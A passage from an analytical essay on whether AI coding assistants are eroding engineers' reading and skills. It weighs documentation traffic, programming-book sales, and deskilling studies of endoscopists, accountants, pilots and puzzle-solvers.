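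The publicity attracted sponsors at a time when the documentation no longer brought in money. Vercel, Google AI Studio and several other companies committed to sponsorships on January 8, according to PPC Land's *tech giants rush to sponsor tailwind css after devastating layoffs*. Wathan later told Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship alone covered the company's expenses.

Tailwind is only one site, and its experience may not be typical. Developers of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, discussed the case in *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* The person who started the thread said they could not tell whether the same was happening to their own site because it had no analytics. Rising traffic at a documentation site would not prove that more people were visiting, since total traffic can include automated programs. PPC Land notes that Wikipedia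 lost 8% of its human traffic in a year, but its total visits rose because automated traffic grew by more than human traffic fell.

### When the agent does the reading

Some of those programs read on an engineer's behalf. Wathan announced the layoffs in a reply to a proposal to publish Tailwind's documentation as plain text that language models could read easily. He had left the proposal alone for months because he thought it would help users but further reduce visits. Google, by contrast, has opened about 40 million documents to AI tools and refreshes its index every day, according to PPC Land. One participant in the Django discussion pointed out that if an agent runs the command that creates a new project, only the agent will see a sponsor's message printed there.

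Human visits to the documentation can therefore fall while its use rises. Marit's agent may read four pages about database connections and give her two sentences. Her code may follow the documentation more closely than it did in 2019, even though she reads less of it. Even then, a visit didn't always involve much reading. She might have copied one line and left within ten seconds, and the site would have counted that the same as half an hour of study.

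In its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI agent; respondents could choose both. Searches now often begin with an AI summary, so the 83% doesn't show how many people still read the pages they find. The survey also found that 64% visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit it more often to check the sources of AI answers. The true share who visit less is probably higher, because the survey overrepresents frequent users of the site.

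It is much less clear how much engineers read of what an assistant tells them. In the same Stack Overflow survey (2026), 93% consider it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources, and 48% say they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. These are attitudes, and someone can value citations without opening them. Qiao and colleagues watched professional web developers use an agent. Some hardly opened the source code, but they may have read the agent's explanations closely.

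Researchers could measure this directly by recording engineers' screens and eye movements while an agent explains a fix, then asking what the explanation said. They could give a second group the old search results for the same fault and ask both groups about details nobody had requested, such as the setting that closes idle connections. If the agent's users knew the fix but not the setting, that would show fairly precisely what engineers used to learn from the reading they no longer do.

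## Programming books and long technical reading

Most visits to documentation are quick searches for one fact, but an engineer who works through a technical book spends many hours on material she doesn't need yet. Book sales should therefore be a better sign of whether engineers still read at length. Two often-cited figures are a 16.9% fall in computer book sales in the first nine months of 2023 and a 22.3% fall in professional book sales in August 2025. The first is now three years old, and the second covers a single month in a category that also includes medicine and law.

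### What the sales figures cover

The 16.9% comes from Publishers Weekly's *Print Units Fell 4.1% in First Nine Months of 2023* (2023), which compares US print sales with those in the same months of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two periods, which makes the comparison useful. Adult nonfiction as a whole fell 4.8%, so computer books did about 13% worse than nonfiction generally:

1 − (1 − 0.169) / (1 − 0.048) = 13%

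The magazine wrote that computer books "continued to slump", so their decline had started earlier, though possibly only earlier in 2023. Books on home and gardening fell almost as much, by 14.5%, and graphic novels fell 24.3% after a boom in 2021 and 2022. Chatbots can hardly explain either decline. The count also leaves out e-books and online libraries, where an engineer can read the same books.

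Later figures for computer books alone are hard to find. Cyrus (2026), in *Nobody Cracks Open a Programming Book Anymore*, notes that Publishers Weekly stopped mentioning the category in its summaries in 2024 and 2025. He treats the omission as a sign of decline, but a magazine can drop a small category for other reasons.

Cyrus also quotes the 22.3% fall, and concludes that "the technical end is bleeding out". That figure comes from the Association of American Publishers' *AAP August 2025 StatShot Report*, and it measures publishers' revenue from business, medical, legal, technical and scientific books together. Other months look very different:

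| US revenue from professional books | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | −15.1% |
| August 2025 | −22.3% |
| January–August 2025 | −9.8% |
| December 2025 | +13.5% |
| All of 2025 | −6.5% |
| June 2026 | −3.4% |
| January–June 2026 | +1.7% |

The May figure is from Publishers Weekly's *Book Publishing Sales Fell Across the Board in May* (2025), and the others are from the Association of American Publishers, which in 2026 called the category "Professional & Scholarly Publishing".

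August's revenue was $31.7 million, about $9 million less than a year before. In a category that small, a few large orders arriving a month late could noticeably change a month's total. Someone who cited December instead of August could have reported a sharp rise.

The yearly total also hides a change of direction. Revenue for all of 2025 was $433 million, and the percentages imply about $463 million for 2024. For the first eight months, the figures are about $280 million and $310 million. That leaves the same amount for the last four months of each year:

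2024: 463 − 310 = $153 million

2025: 433 − 280 = $153 million

So the whole loss had happened by the end of August, and sales then held level. This result is approximate, because the participating publishers vary and sometimes restate old figures. But the decline stopped as agents spread in late 2025 and 2026, when it should have steepened if AI were driving this category down. Some publishers still did badly. Publishers Weekly called professional books the one weak spot in Wiley's results for the quarter ending in January 2026.

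None of this rules out a collapse in sales of programming books. If they brought in 5% of the category's revenue and lost half their sales, the category would shrink by 2.5%, and a good year for law books could offset that completely. The professional-book figures for any month are therefore nearly useless as evidence about engineers.

### Authors and publishers

Jon Bodner wrote *Learning Go*, an introduction to the programming language Go, for the technical publisher O'Reilly. By his count, it sold 367 paperbacks in March 2025 and 124 in March 2026, a fall of two-thirds. But monthly sales vary widely, with 165 copies sold in April 2025 and 484 in November. His monthly figures add up to 1,261 copies from April to September 2025 and 1,429 over the next six months. Christmas may have raised the second total, and the last three months were all weak. Bodner says that sales are down but have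 gone up and down before.

The first edition came out in 2021 and sold about 14,300 English paperbacks and e-books, presumably most of them in the three years before the second edition replaced it. The second has sold about 11,300 in a little over two years. Both sold roughly 5,000 copies a year, which doesn't suggest a collapse.

Most of Bodner's income from the book comes from O'Reilly's subscription platform, and that income has been falling. He partly blames the edition's age, and he suspects that people are cancelling their subscriptions and relying on language models.

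O'Reilly has published some figures on what its remaining subscribers study. O'Reilly's *UK tech professionals shift learning towards AI as coding skills evolve* (2026) compares British use of the platform in the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025:

| Topic | Change in UK use |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing | +117% |
| Generative AI | +89% |
| Clean Code | +19% |
| C#, a programming language | +17% |
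| Git | −20% |
| Agile, a way of organizing software projects | −31% |
| Programming Fundamentals | −73% |

O'Reilly thinks experienced developers now pick up coding skills from their assistants while they work, and spend their training time on AI. That may explain the drop in Git, but it doesn't explain the largest fall, in programming fundamentals, very well, because experienced developers had little reason to study those in 2025 either. The readers who left are more likely to be beginners, who may have switched to a chatbot or given up on the career, as many computing students seem to have done. O'Reilly doesn't say how many readers are behind each percentage or whether total use rose. Its platform also offers courses and live events, so not all of the use it measures is reading.

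Demand for O'Reilly's material on AI grew while demand for the rest fell, which suggests that many people still want long explanations, but on different subjects. If chatbots were simply replacing teachers, a possibility that Josh Comeau's falling course sales left open, demand for the AI material should have fallen too. Printed books may be following the same pattern. A Russian bookshop chain's sales of books about AI rose 40% in a year, according to CNews' *Продажи книг по искусственному интеллекту выросли на 40% за год* (2026). Chatbots may also be weaker on the newest AI tools than on older subjects, which would give learners another reason to look elsewhere.

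The steepest fall on record is in advice books. Tim Ferriss, who wrote *The 4-Hour Workweek*, gives US print sales for his five books in *Has AI Already Killed Nonfiction* (2026). They fell 5% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and by June 2026 they were on course to fall another 57%. Together these changes would leave about a fifth of the 2022 level:

0.95 × 0.87 × 0.54 × 0.43 = 19%

This timing fits the spread of AI much better than the professional-book figures do. Ferriss's books are old, though, and one of them went viral on TikTok in 2024, which makes the 2025 fall look worse. But US sales of self-help books fell too, by 26.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Ferriss describes *The 4-Hour Body* as partly a "lookup table" for questions like how to sleep better, and he thinks a free chatbot now answers them more conveniently. Many programming books are also lookup tables in this sense.

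People in technical publishing also blame AI, but with less evidence. *Please, Support Books* (2025) says language models have had a "significant impact" on technical book sales. Its writer has published with the Pragmatic Bookshelf, a small programming publisher, but the post gives no figures and was promoting a half-price sale. A Book Apart (2024), which published books for web designers, stopped taking on new titles in March 2024. It cited production costs, fulfilment and operations, and did not mention AI.

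Publishers' reactions to AI can also leave engineers with less to read. In *I canceled my book deal*, Henley (2025) describes a planned book of classic programming projects, such as writing a compiler. He started in early 2023, and his publisher soon told him that all its future books would involve AI. He refused to add AI, but he began to wonder why anyone would buy his tutorials when ChatGPT could write one for any project. He was also missing deadlines and planning a wedding, so AI was only one of his reasons for stopping. After he told the story, many people wrote to say they wanted the book, and he opened pre-orders for an e-book.

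### Older reasons for buying fewer books

Programming books had strong competitors long before 2022. In the 1990s an engineer without an internet connection might have needed a printed list of a language's commands. By 2015 she could find the same list free online, and her editor would suggest the right command as she typed. This would have cut book sales without much reducing engineers' knowledge, because few people read such lists from end to end.

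Video courses replaced some books, but they are also a form of long study. Piracy reduced book sales, but people who download a pirated copy may still read it. Phones are the most worrying of the older causes for reading itself, because they can take up the free time engineers would use to read, whether or not those engineers use AI at work.

Reading was declining well beyond engineering. A study described in Publishers Weekly found that 16% of American adults read for pleasure on a typical day in 2023, a 20-year low. Nonfiction has also lost ground to fiction over the past decade. *Is the nonfiction book market collapsing?* (Bransford, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Sean deLone, an editor at Simon & Schuster, who attributes this partly to a collapse of trust in authority. The book industry's revenue still rose 2.5% from 2024 to 2025, according to the Association of American Publishers'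 *AAP StatShot Annual Report*.

The job market may matter as much as any of these. Advertisements for software jobs peaked in early 2022, and with fewer openings, fewer people may have set out to become programmers and bought introductions to Python. That could explain some of the 2023 fall in computer book sales even if working engineers read as much as before.

YouTube and podcasts were already popular when Ferriss's books were selling steadily, so they are a poor explanation for a sudden fall in advice book sales, although some publishers blame them. For programming books, nobody has published sales data detailed enough to show whether there was a sudden fall.

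### Readers who notice a change

Greg Wilson, who wrote the textbook *Software Design by Example*, writes in *No More Encyclopedias* (2025) that he now struggles to read more than a few pages of technical prose at a time, even when the subject engrosses him. He thinks language models are making people less patient, but he says Stack Overflow did too, and search engines before it.

Joe Reis, who writes about data engineering, still finishes a book or two every week. In *The Post-Literate Engineer* he says reading takes more deliberate effort than it did when he could easily finish 300 pages in a day. He describes himself as short of time and attention, and most of his complaints about reading concern screens and social media. His title, however, refers to an engineer who ships systems "they can't read, explain, challenge, or own". Whether an engineer reads books doesn't determine whether she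 fits that description.

*This past year I've read so much text and so few books* (Khalid, 2026) gives the clearest account of one kind of reading replacing another. Khalid, who was born in 2004, read more than 60 books in 2020 and now reads at least one a month. The drop proves little, because a teenager in a pandemic year had more free time than a working engineer has. He worries that he reads a great many answers from language models and mistakes reading them for understanding.

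He describes this happening when he tried to learn about AI agents. He had the assistant write the routine code, because that wasn't what he wanted to learn. Then he had it write the evaluation, which he had never done before, and then debug it. In the end he asked it to explain code he had meant to write himself. Each shortcut seemed reasonable, but the assistant ended up doing the whole exercise.

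Engineers describe different reading habits in *Have you changed the way (and what) you learn?*, a discussion among users of the programming language Elixir. One, in his forties, began having trouble focusing on books only in the last two or three years, while his concentration on everything else improved. He thinks many books are bad. Another prefers printed books because a computer offers too many distractions, and distrusts language models after too many wrong answers. A third started learning about databases from books, but they leave out the details he needs now, so he reads other people's code and its change history, which is also long technical reading but isn't counted in book sales figures.

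A survey could show how common each of these is, but apparently nobody has asked engineers the same questions about their reading before and after 2023. Grenyer polled 173 people in the software industry in 2025 for *Do software engineering professionals still read?*. Of these, 109 (63%) read for their career at least occasionally, and 53% preferred physical books. He recruited colleagues and LinkedIn contacts to gauge interest in a book he was writing, so keen readers were probably more likely to answer. Without an earlier poll, we can't tell whether the share who read has changed.

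### An ordered account, or an answer

The main argument for books is that their authors have decided what the reader needs to know and in which order. Khalid compares a book to a tree, in which the reader learns each idea before the ones that depend on it. Asking a language model is more like taking the shortest path to one idea. A photographer who asks a chatbot for portrait settings gets good portraits, but doesn't know what to change when a photo of a waterfall at midday comes out white, because nobody has explained how a camera controls light.

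Rust works the same way. Each piece of data in a Rust program has one owner. If Marit's code passes a customer's record to a function and then tries to use the record again, the program won't compile, because the function now owns the record. The agent makes a quick fix by adding `.clone()`, which gives the function a copy instead. The program runs, and Marit learns that `.clone()` gets rid of the error. Her book would probably have explained borrowing first, which lets a function read a record without owning it, so she would have known that no copy was needed. Without that explanation, she has no reason to question the copy, and her service copies a large record on every request.

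A better agent would borrow the record in the first place, and the program would be fine. But Marit still wouldn't know why, and she wouldn't recognize the mistake in someone else's code. Wilson thinks the remaining purpose of technical books is to give readers the mental model they need to ask a good question and recognize a useful answer. *Please, Support Books* singles out Rust as a language that requires this kind of study, especially from experienced programmers, who have habits to unlearn.

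One could reply that most programming books never did this. Wilson reached his view after reading a guide to Polars, a Python library for analyzing data. The guide is well written, but he doubts he will open it again. Its tables of commands repeat the online documentation, and an assistant can write similar short examples for his own data. Cyrus, who is fond of old programming books, concedes that print was the wrong medium for them because readers had to retype the code. If eight of the ten books on Marit's shelf are reference works, she could replace them with an agent and be better off. Sales would fall by 80%, but she would be harmed only if she gave up the other two as well.

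O'Reilly's figures don't show readers making that distinction. Clean Code, which is more about judgement than commands, grew. But use of Programming Fundamentals, which ought to contain the ideas everything else depends on, fell by nearly three-quarters.

Cyrus values books for another reason, that they forced people to go slowly. He thinks programmers remembered things because they had typed them. The Trio experiment gives a little evidence against this, since the nine people who retyped the assistant's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. But people who copied code from a book made errors, such as the missing semicolons Cyrus remembers, and had to find them themselves, whereas the Trio participants had an assistant that could fix the code.

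Ferriss believes a book's order and stories can change what readers do. He says that busy friends used to ask him for a few bullet points on losing weight instead of reading his 608-page book, and none of them followed the advice, while thousands of readers lost more than 100 pounds. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because millions of people bought the book. If 5,000 of two million buyers lost that much weight, that would be one in 400. At that rate, a few dozen friends could all have read every page without any of them losing 100 pounds.

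An assistant can also provide an ordered account. Marit could ask for a ten-week course in Rust, with each lesson building on the last and an exercise at the end, and then ask what she had forgotten to ask about. Nobody seems to have compared such a course with a book; the Trio experiment and Bergh and Vassar's study both compared an assistant with web search. The course's likely weakness is that the assistant, unlike a book, will do the exercises whenever she asks, as it did for Khalid.

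How much this matters depends on what Marit already knows. One of the Elixir programmers finds AI excellent for going deeper into subjects where he is competent, but much harder to learn from when he starts from nothing, because he has to decide what to study and how. Khalid recommends studying a new field in depth and handing routine work in a familiar one to AI. They agree, though each is generalizing mainly from his own experience. By their rule, Marit can skip the reference books on server software, since she has nine years in the job, but should read the one on Rust.

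## Skill loss measured in other occupations

Researchers have tested whether doctors and airline pilots lose skills that they used for years and then handed to a tool. A Finnish company unintentionally ran a similar test when it withdrew software that its accountants had relied on for a decade. None of the experiments on programmers tested this kind of skill loss, and nobody has done a long-run study of programmers, so these cases are the nearest substitute. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found none about deskilling.

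### Polish endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so the rate is a standard measure of how well they perform colonoscopies.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

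| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the tool | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Among the 1,443 patients the doctors examined without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that they had expected little or no effect. They thought that because the rate fell at several clinics and among most of the doctors, the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

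The clinics had randomized which days the tool was on, but they couldn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after it was introduced, and no clinic went without the tool for comparison. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was missing from more than a third of the records, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

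Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. If doctors were busier, they may have been more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The study had not counted screening colonoscopies, so if the additional examinations replaced them, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies counted. But patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have affected the result.

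The detection rate on days when the tool was on adds to this doubt. In a randomized trial that the paper cites, the same tool raised detection by about 20%, which would have lifted the Polish rate from 28.4% to 34%, but the rate with the tool on was 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection on days with and without the tool. A change in patients or working conditions would do that, as would doctors becoming less attentive all the time.

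A few doctors also account for most of the fall. The five women among the 19 went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. Multiplying each fall by the number of later patients gives the number of missing detections:

women: 174 × 15.1% = 26

men: 474 × 2.8% = 13

Five doctors therefore produced about two-thirds of the shortfall, and the men's decline could easily be due to chance. The difference between the sexes is probably a coincidence. People who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the clinics that started with the highest rates.

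### Atrophy or inattention

Even if the tool did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did 47% of their later colonoscopies without it. Gan and Gan's formula shows how fast the skill would have had to fade. Suppose unaided practice halved and skill fell from 100 to 79 in three months, in line with the detection rate. If q is the share of the skill that survives three months without practice:

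100q + 50(1 − q) = 79, so q = 0.58

If the measured decline were a true loss of skill, a doctor who took three months' leave would come back having lost 42% of a skill built up over 27 years, which is hard to believe. Venet Osmani also doubts that a true loss could happen so quickly, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who rely on such a tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when the tool was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may also shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmless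 as long as hospitals ensure that doctors can still cope when the tool fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials to test whether the effect is real.

One such trial came out in June 2026, with Yuichi Mori again among the researchers. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a tool, then with one, and then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma, of 5 mm or more:

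| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After the tool was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change ranges from a drop of about 5 points to a gain of about 2, so a small lasting loss remains possible.

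The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. An effect caused by inattention would fade more readily than one caused by lost ability. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and these are usually large. If they were mainly missing small growths, the Norwegian trial would not have detected a similar decline. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after a tool was introduced, though they caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

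*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for the Polish result, which gives reason to suspect that routine AI help can change how experts work within months, but is weak evidence that they lose the ability itself.

### Accountants who lost their software

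Lenharo describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when their employer took away a program they had used for more than a decade. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewing 16 people at the Finnish company and its software supplier. Only three of them, two accountants and their manager, had used both the old program and its replacement, and nobody tested their skills.

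The old program calculated depreciation, the yearly loss in value of assets such as machinery that a company records in its accounts. Finnish companies may record different amounts in their accounts and their tax returns, and small mismatches can build up over years until they are hard to trace. The program handled all of this and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not do this work, and the accountants had to do the calculations themselves, mostly in spreadsheets.

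One accountant found she had lost much of her skill at the work, while the other had never done it without the program and so had not developed the skill. *AI as Teammate* calls the same situation in medical training "never-skilling".

Both accountants had also lost track of what the program did. Before the change, the company asked them which features they needed, and they couldn't give a full list. The company left out a function that someone had called a luxury. That function allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, and for two years nobody allocated them. The accountants found out only when the balance sheet stopped matching. The program had included explanations of its calculations, but the accountants had rarely read them because the program never seemed to go wrong.

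### What the pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured different skills separately in 16 airline pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. They put the pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation piece by piece.

The pilots could still fly by hand. With the autopilot and the steering guidance display off, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses while approaching the airport. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four when the autopilot was flying, and five of 48 altitudes, compared with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way.

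They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons on the ground:

| Task | Pilots who got it right |
|---|---|
| Tune in to the beacon | 15 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 12 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 9 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after breaking off | 10 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

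The pilots were also poor at diagnosing instrument failures. The researchers disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but five of the 16 did not compare a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

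Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd readings. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This might mean that pilots who stop following the automation lose their navigation skills, or just that inattentive people navigate badly.

An older study they describe did include a baseline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but their mental arithmetic, sense of position and memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. The airline pilots showed the same pattern after long use of automation, which makes it more likely that their weaknesses came partly from disuse. American rules also reflect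 this difference. Pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

A study of essay writing has had more publicity than any of these, but it provides less evidence about lost skill. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some used ChatGPT, some a search engine and some neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for people who worry about offloading, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly.

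Those results cover how people worked while they had help and how well they remembered a particular text. A weaker signal may only mean that they were working less hard, as anyone does with an assistant. Their poor recall does not necessarily mean they had become worse writers. It resembles that of the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* who could not recognize their own code.

The last session bears on that more directly, because the ChatGPT users then had to write without it. They again showed weaker brain activity. But only 18 of the 54 people took part, and only about nine of those had been using ChatGPT. That is too few to support much of a conclusion, especially if the people who came back differed from those who didn't. The others had also practiced writing essays unaided for three sessions, so the gap may reflect that practice rather than any loss among the ChatGPT users.

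In *Comment on*, a formal commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize its sample size, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analysis from what the researchers disclosed. *PAUSE* mentions evidence of lasting harm from a larger analysis, which covered 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could do, and later did worse on supervised questions. Because these students were still learning, this is evidence about skill formation.

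### Which parts of programming are like these

Steering an aircraft has hardly any counterpart in programming, apart from typing and navigating an editor, so the pilots' most reassuring result, the one on steering, applies least to programmers. Jarett Malouf kept the concept of a tree but lost the fluency to write one in Java. Writing a tree means recalling a series of steps, which is among the things Mengelkoch's pilots forgot, so his trouble resembles theirs even though it may look like the opposite.

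Finding the cause of a failure is much closer to what the airline pilots did badly. When Marit's payment service fails under load, she has to keep in mind which requests are waiting for which connections, and compare sources of information when they disagree. If her agent has done this for two years, the pilots' performance gives reason to expect that she will notice something is wrong but struggle to work out what. Unlike a pilot with only seconds to respond to an approaching stall, though, she can usually stop, read the documentation and try again.

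Reviewing an agent's code is somewhat like performing a colonoscopy, since both involve searching a lot of sound material for an occasional fault. But a trained eye can see an adenoma, whereas a reviewer finds many bugs only by working out what the code will do. The similarity is greatest when a second agent marks suspicious lines. Marit might come to rely on the marks and read less carefully on a project without that agent. Judging by the Norwegian evidence, she might also recover quickly once she stopped expecting them.

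The accountants' experience also applies to routine procedures such as releasing a new version. Suppose Marit's agent has always deleted old log files before each release, and her team moves to another tool. Nobody knows about that step, so nobody asks the new tool to do it, and months later the disk fills up and the service stops. This could happen to an engineer whose skills are intact.

Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that problems arise when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Finnish accountants, for example, can face legal penalties for a wrong tax report, regardless of which software produced it. Similarly, Marit's employer still expects her to explain a double charge.

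None of these studies measured how long it takes to regain a lost skill, so they can't show how quickly an engineer could recover one. The Norwegian doctors were back at their starting level after the tool was removed, but nobody had shown that they ever fell below it. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice for the thinking skills but didn't test how much would restore them.

The accountants did recover their lost skills. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked new calculations against the program's past results. They also wrote manuals together and took courses. For the hardest cases, they paid for advice from the program's supplier, whose staff still understood the work. An engineer who has lost a skill can do much the same as long as some colleagues still have it and the agent's earlier work is available to check against.

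## Whether small doses of help avoid the harm

The Finnish accountants had to relearn their work after the program was gone. Some engineers hope to avoid that by using assistants sparingly from the start. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport quotes a senior Silicon Valley engineer who told him in January that he now coded exclusively through Claude Code, which he guessed cut a week's task to two days. Features he built this way later crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand, "using LLMs for narrow or particularly annoying tasks" such as tests and throwaway scripts.

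He changed his habits because of bugs he had missed, and doesn't say he was losing skill. Some commenters on the post do describe losing skill. One says he "completely lost the ability" to do his job over six months in a workflow built around a chatbot, a loss he attributes largely to ADHD. He retaught himself how to plan and work, and no longer uses AI. Another had just returned to coding after working as a manager. He fixed a bug with an agent, reviewed the code for several days and got it through a strict review, then found he could barely explain the fix to his manager. But a third commenter has built one new project after another with Claude Code this year, reports no such trouble and is having a lot of fun.

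*Notes from the AI Coding Transition* (2026), a collection of quotations from engineers' blogs, includes some specific rules. Mario Zechner advises engineers to cap the code an agent writes each day at the amount they can review. Carson Gross tries not to generate full solutions that he will have to support. Vardan Torosyan writes down what he thinks about a problem before he opens any tool. These are all small doses in some sense, but they limit different things: the amount of code generated, the kind of code generated, and the point at which the engineer turns to a tool.

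### How often, how much and when

A dose of help can mean how often an engineer asks, how much of the task she hands over, or whether she asks before or after trying. Suppose Marit asks her agent 20 questions about syntax on Monday while she writes a small Rust service. On Tuesday she sends one request, and the agent writes a whole service. On Wednesday she looks for a bug for 40 minutes, then asks the agent once to find it.

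The number of requests she made can be a misleading measure of how much of the work she did herself. She made the most requests on Monday, but she wrote the program herself that day. She made one request each on Tuesday and Wednesday, but only Wednesday gave her much practice, because she did almost nothing on Tuesday. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students with the agent sent half as many requests as those with the restricted chatbot and understood their code less well.

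### Logic puzzles with hints for sale

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help to change how often people asked for it. They recruited 124 American adults with degrees through Prolific. Participants worked on puzzles that each gave five clues to the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again.

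During the 20 minutes, 42 people had no help. The others could press a button that revealed the position of one randomly chosen object. This "AI" was a simulation that was always right and explained nothing. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost 43 people 0.1 points and 39 people 0.18 points:

0.10 × 15 = 1.5 cents

0.18 × 15 = 2.7 cents

The researchers measured skill as the number of objects people placed correctly per minute, and compared the two phases without help:

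| Help during the middle phase | Average requests | Gain in objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.95 |
| 2.7 cents a request | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 cents a request | 6.7 | 1.32 |

The table is only weak evidence of a dose-response curve. Wu and colleagues used a lenient statistical test, and neither the difference in requests between the two prices nor the difference in gains between cheap help and no help would be significant under the usual one. All three groups were also equally accurate at the end, so the loss was only in speed. People who had paid 1.5 cents took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help. Those who had paid 2.7 cents took 87 seconds, so the smaller dose of help did no visible harm.

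Wu and colleagues then calculated the share of time each participant spent working alone on a puzzle before first asking for help. For example, if two people each spend 100 seconds on a puzzle and ask once, one after 10 seconds and the other after 80, their shares are 10% and 80%. Among people of similar starting ability, those with higher shares improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement.

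That slightly favours Torosyan's rule over simply asking less. The researchers did not tell anyone when to ask, and people who wait 80 seconds before asking may learn more anyway. The estimated effect of working alone was 0.125, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.246, which overlaps heavily with the range for the number of requests, −0.122 to 0.124. The experiment also can't separate the effect of how often people asked from that of how much they handed over, because every request gave away one-sixth of the answer.

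Asking for help late may not help if people ask about the wrong things. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert) analyzed data on 52,000 players on an online chess platform. AI feedback on their failures improved their later play, while feedback on their successes made it worse. The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

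### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

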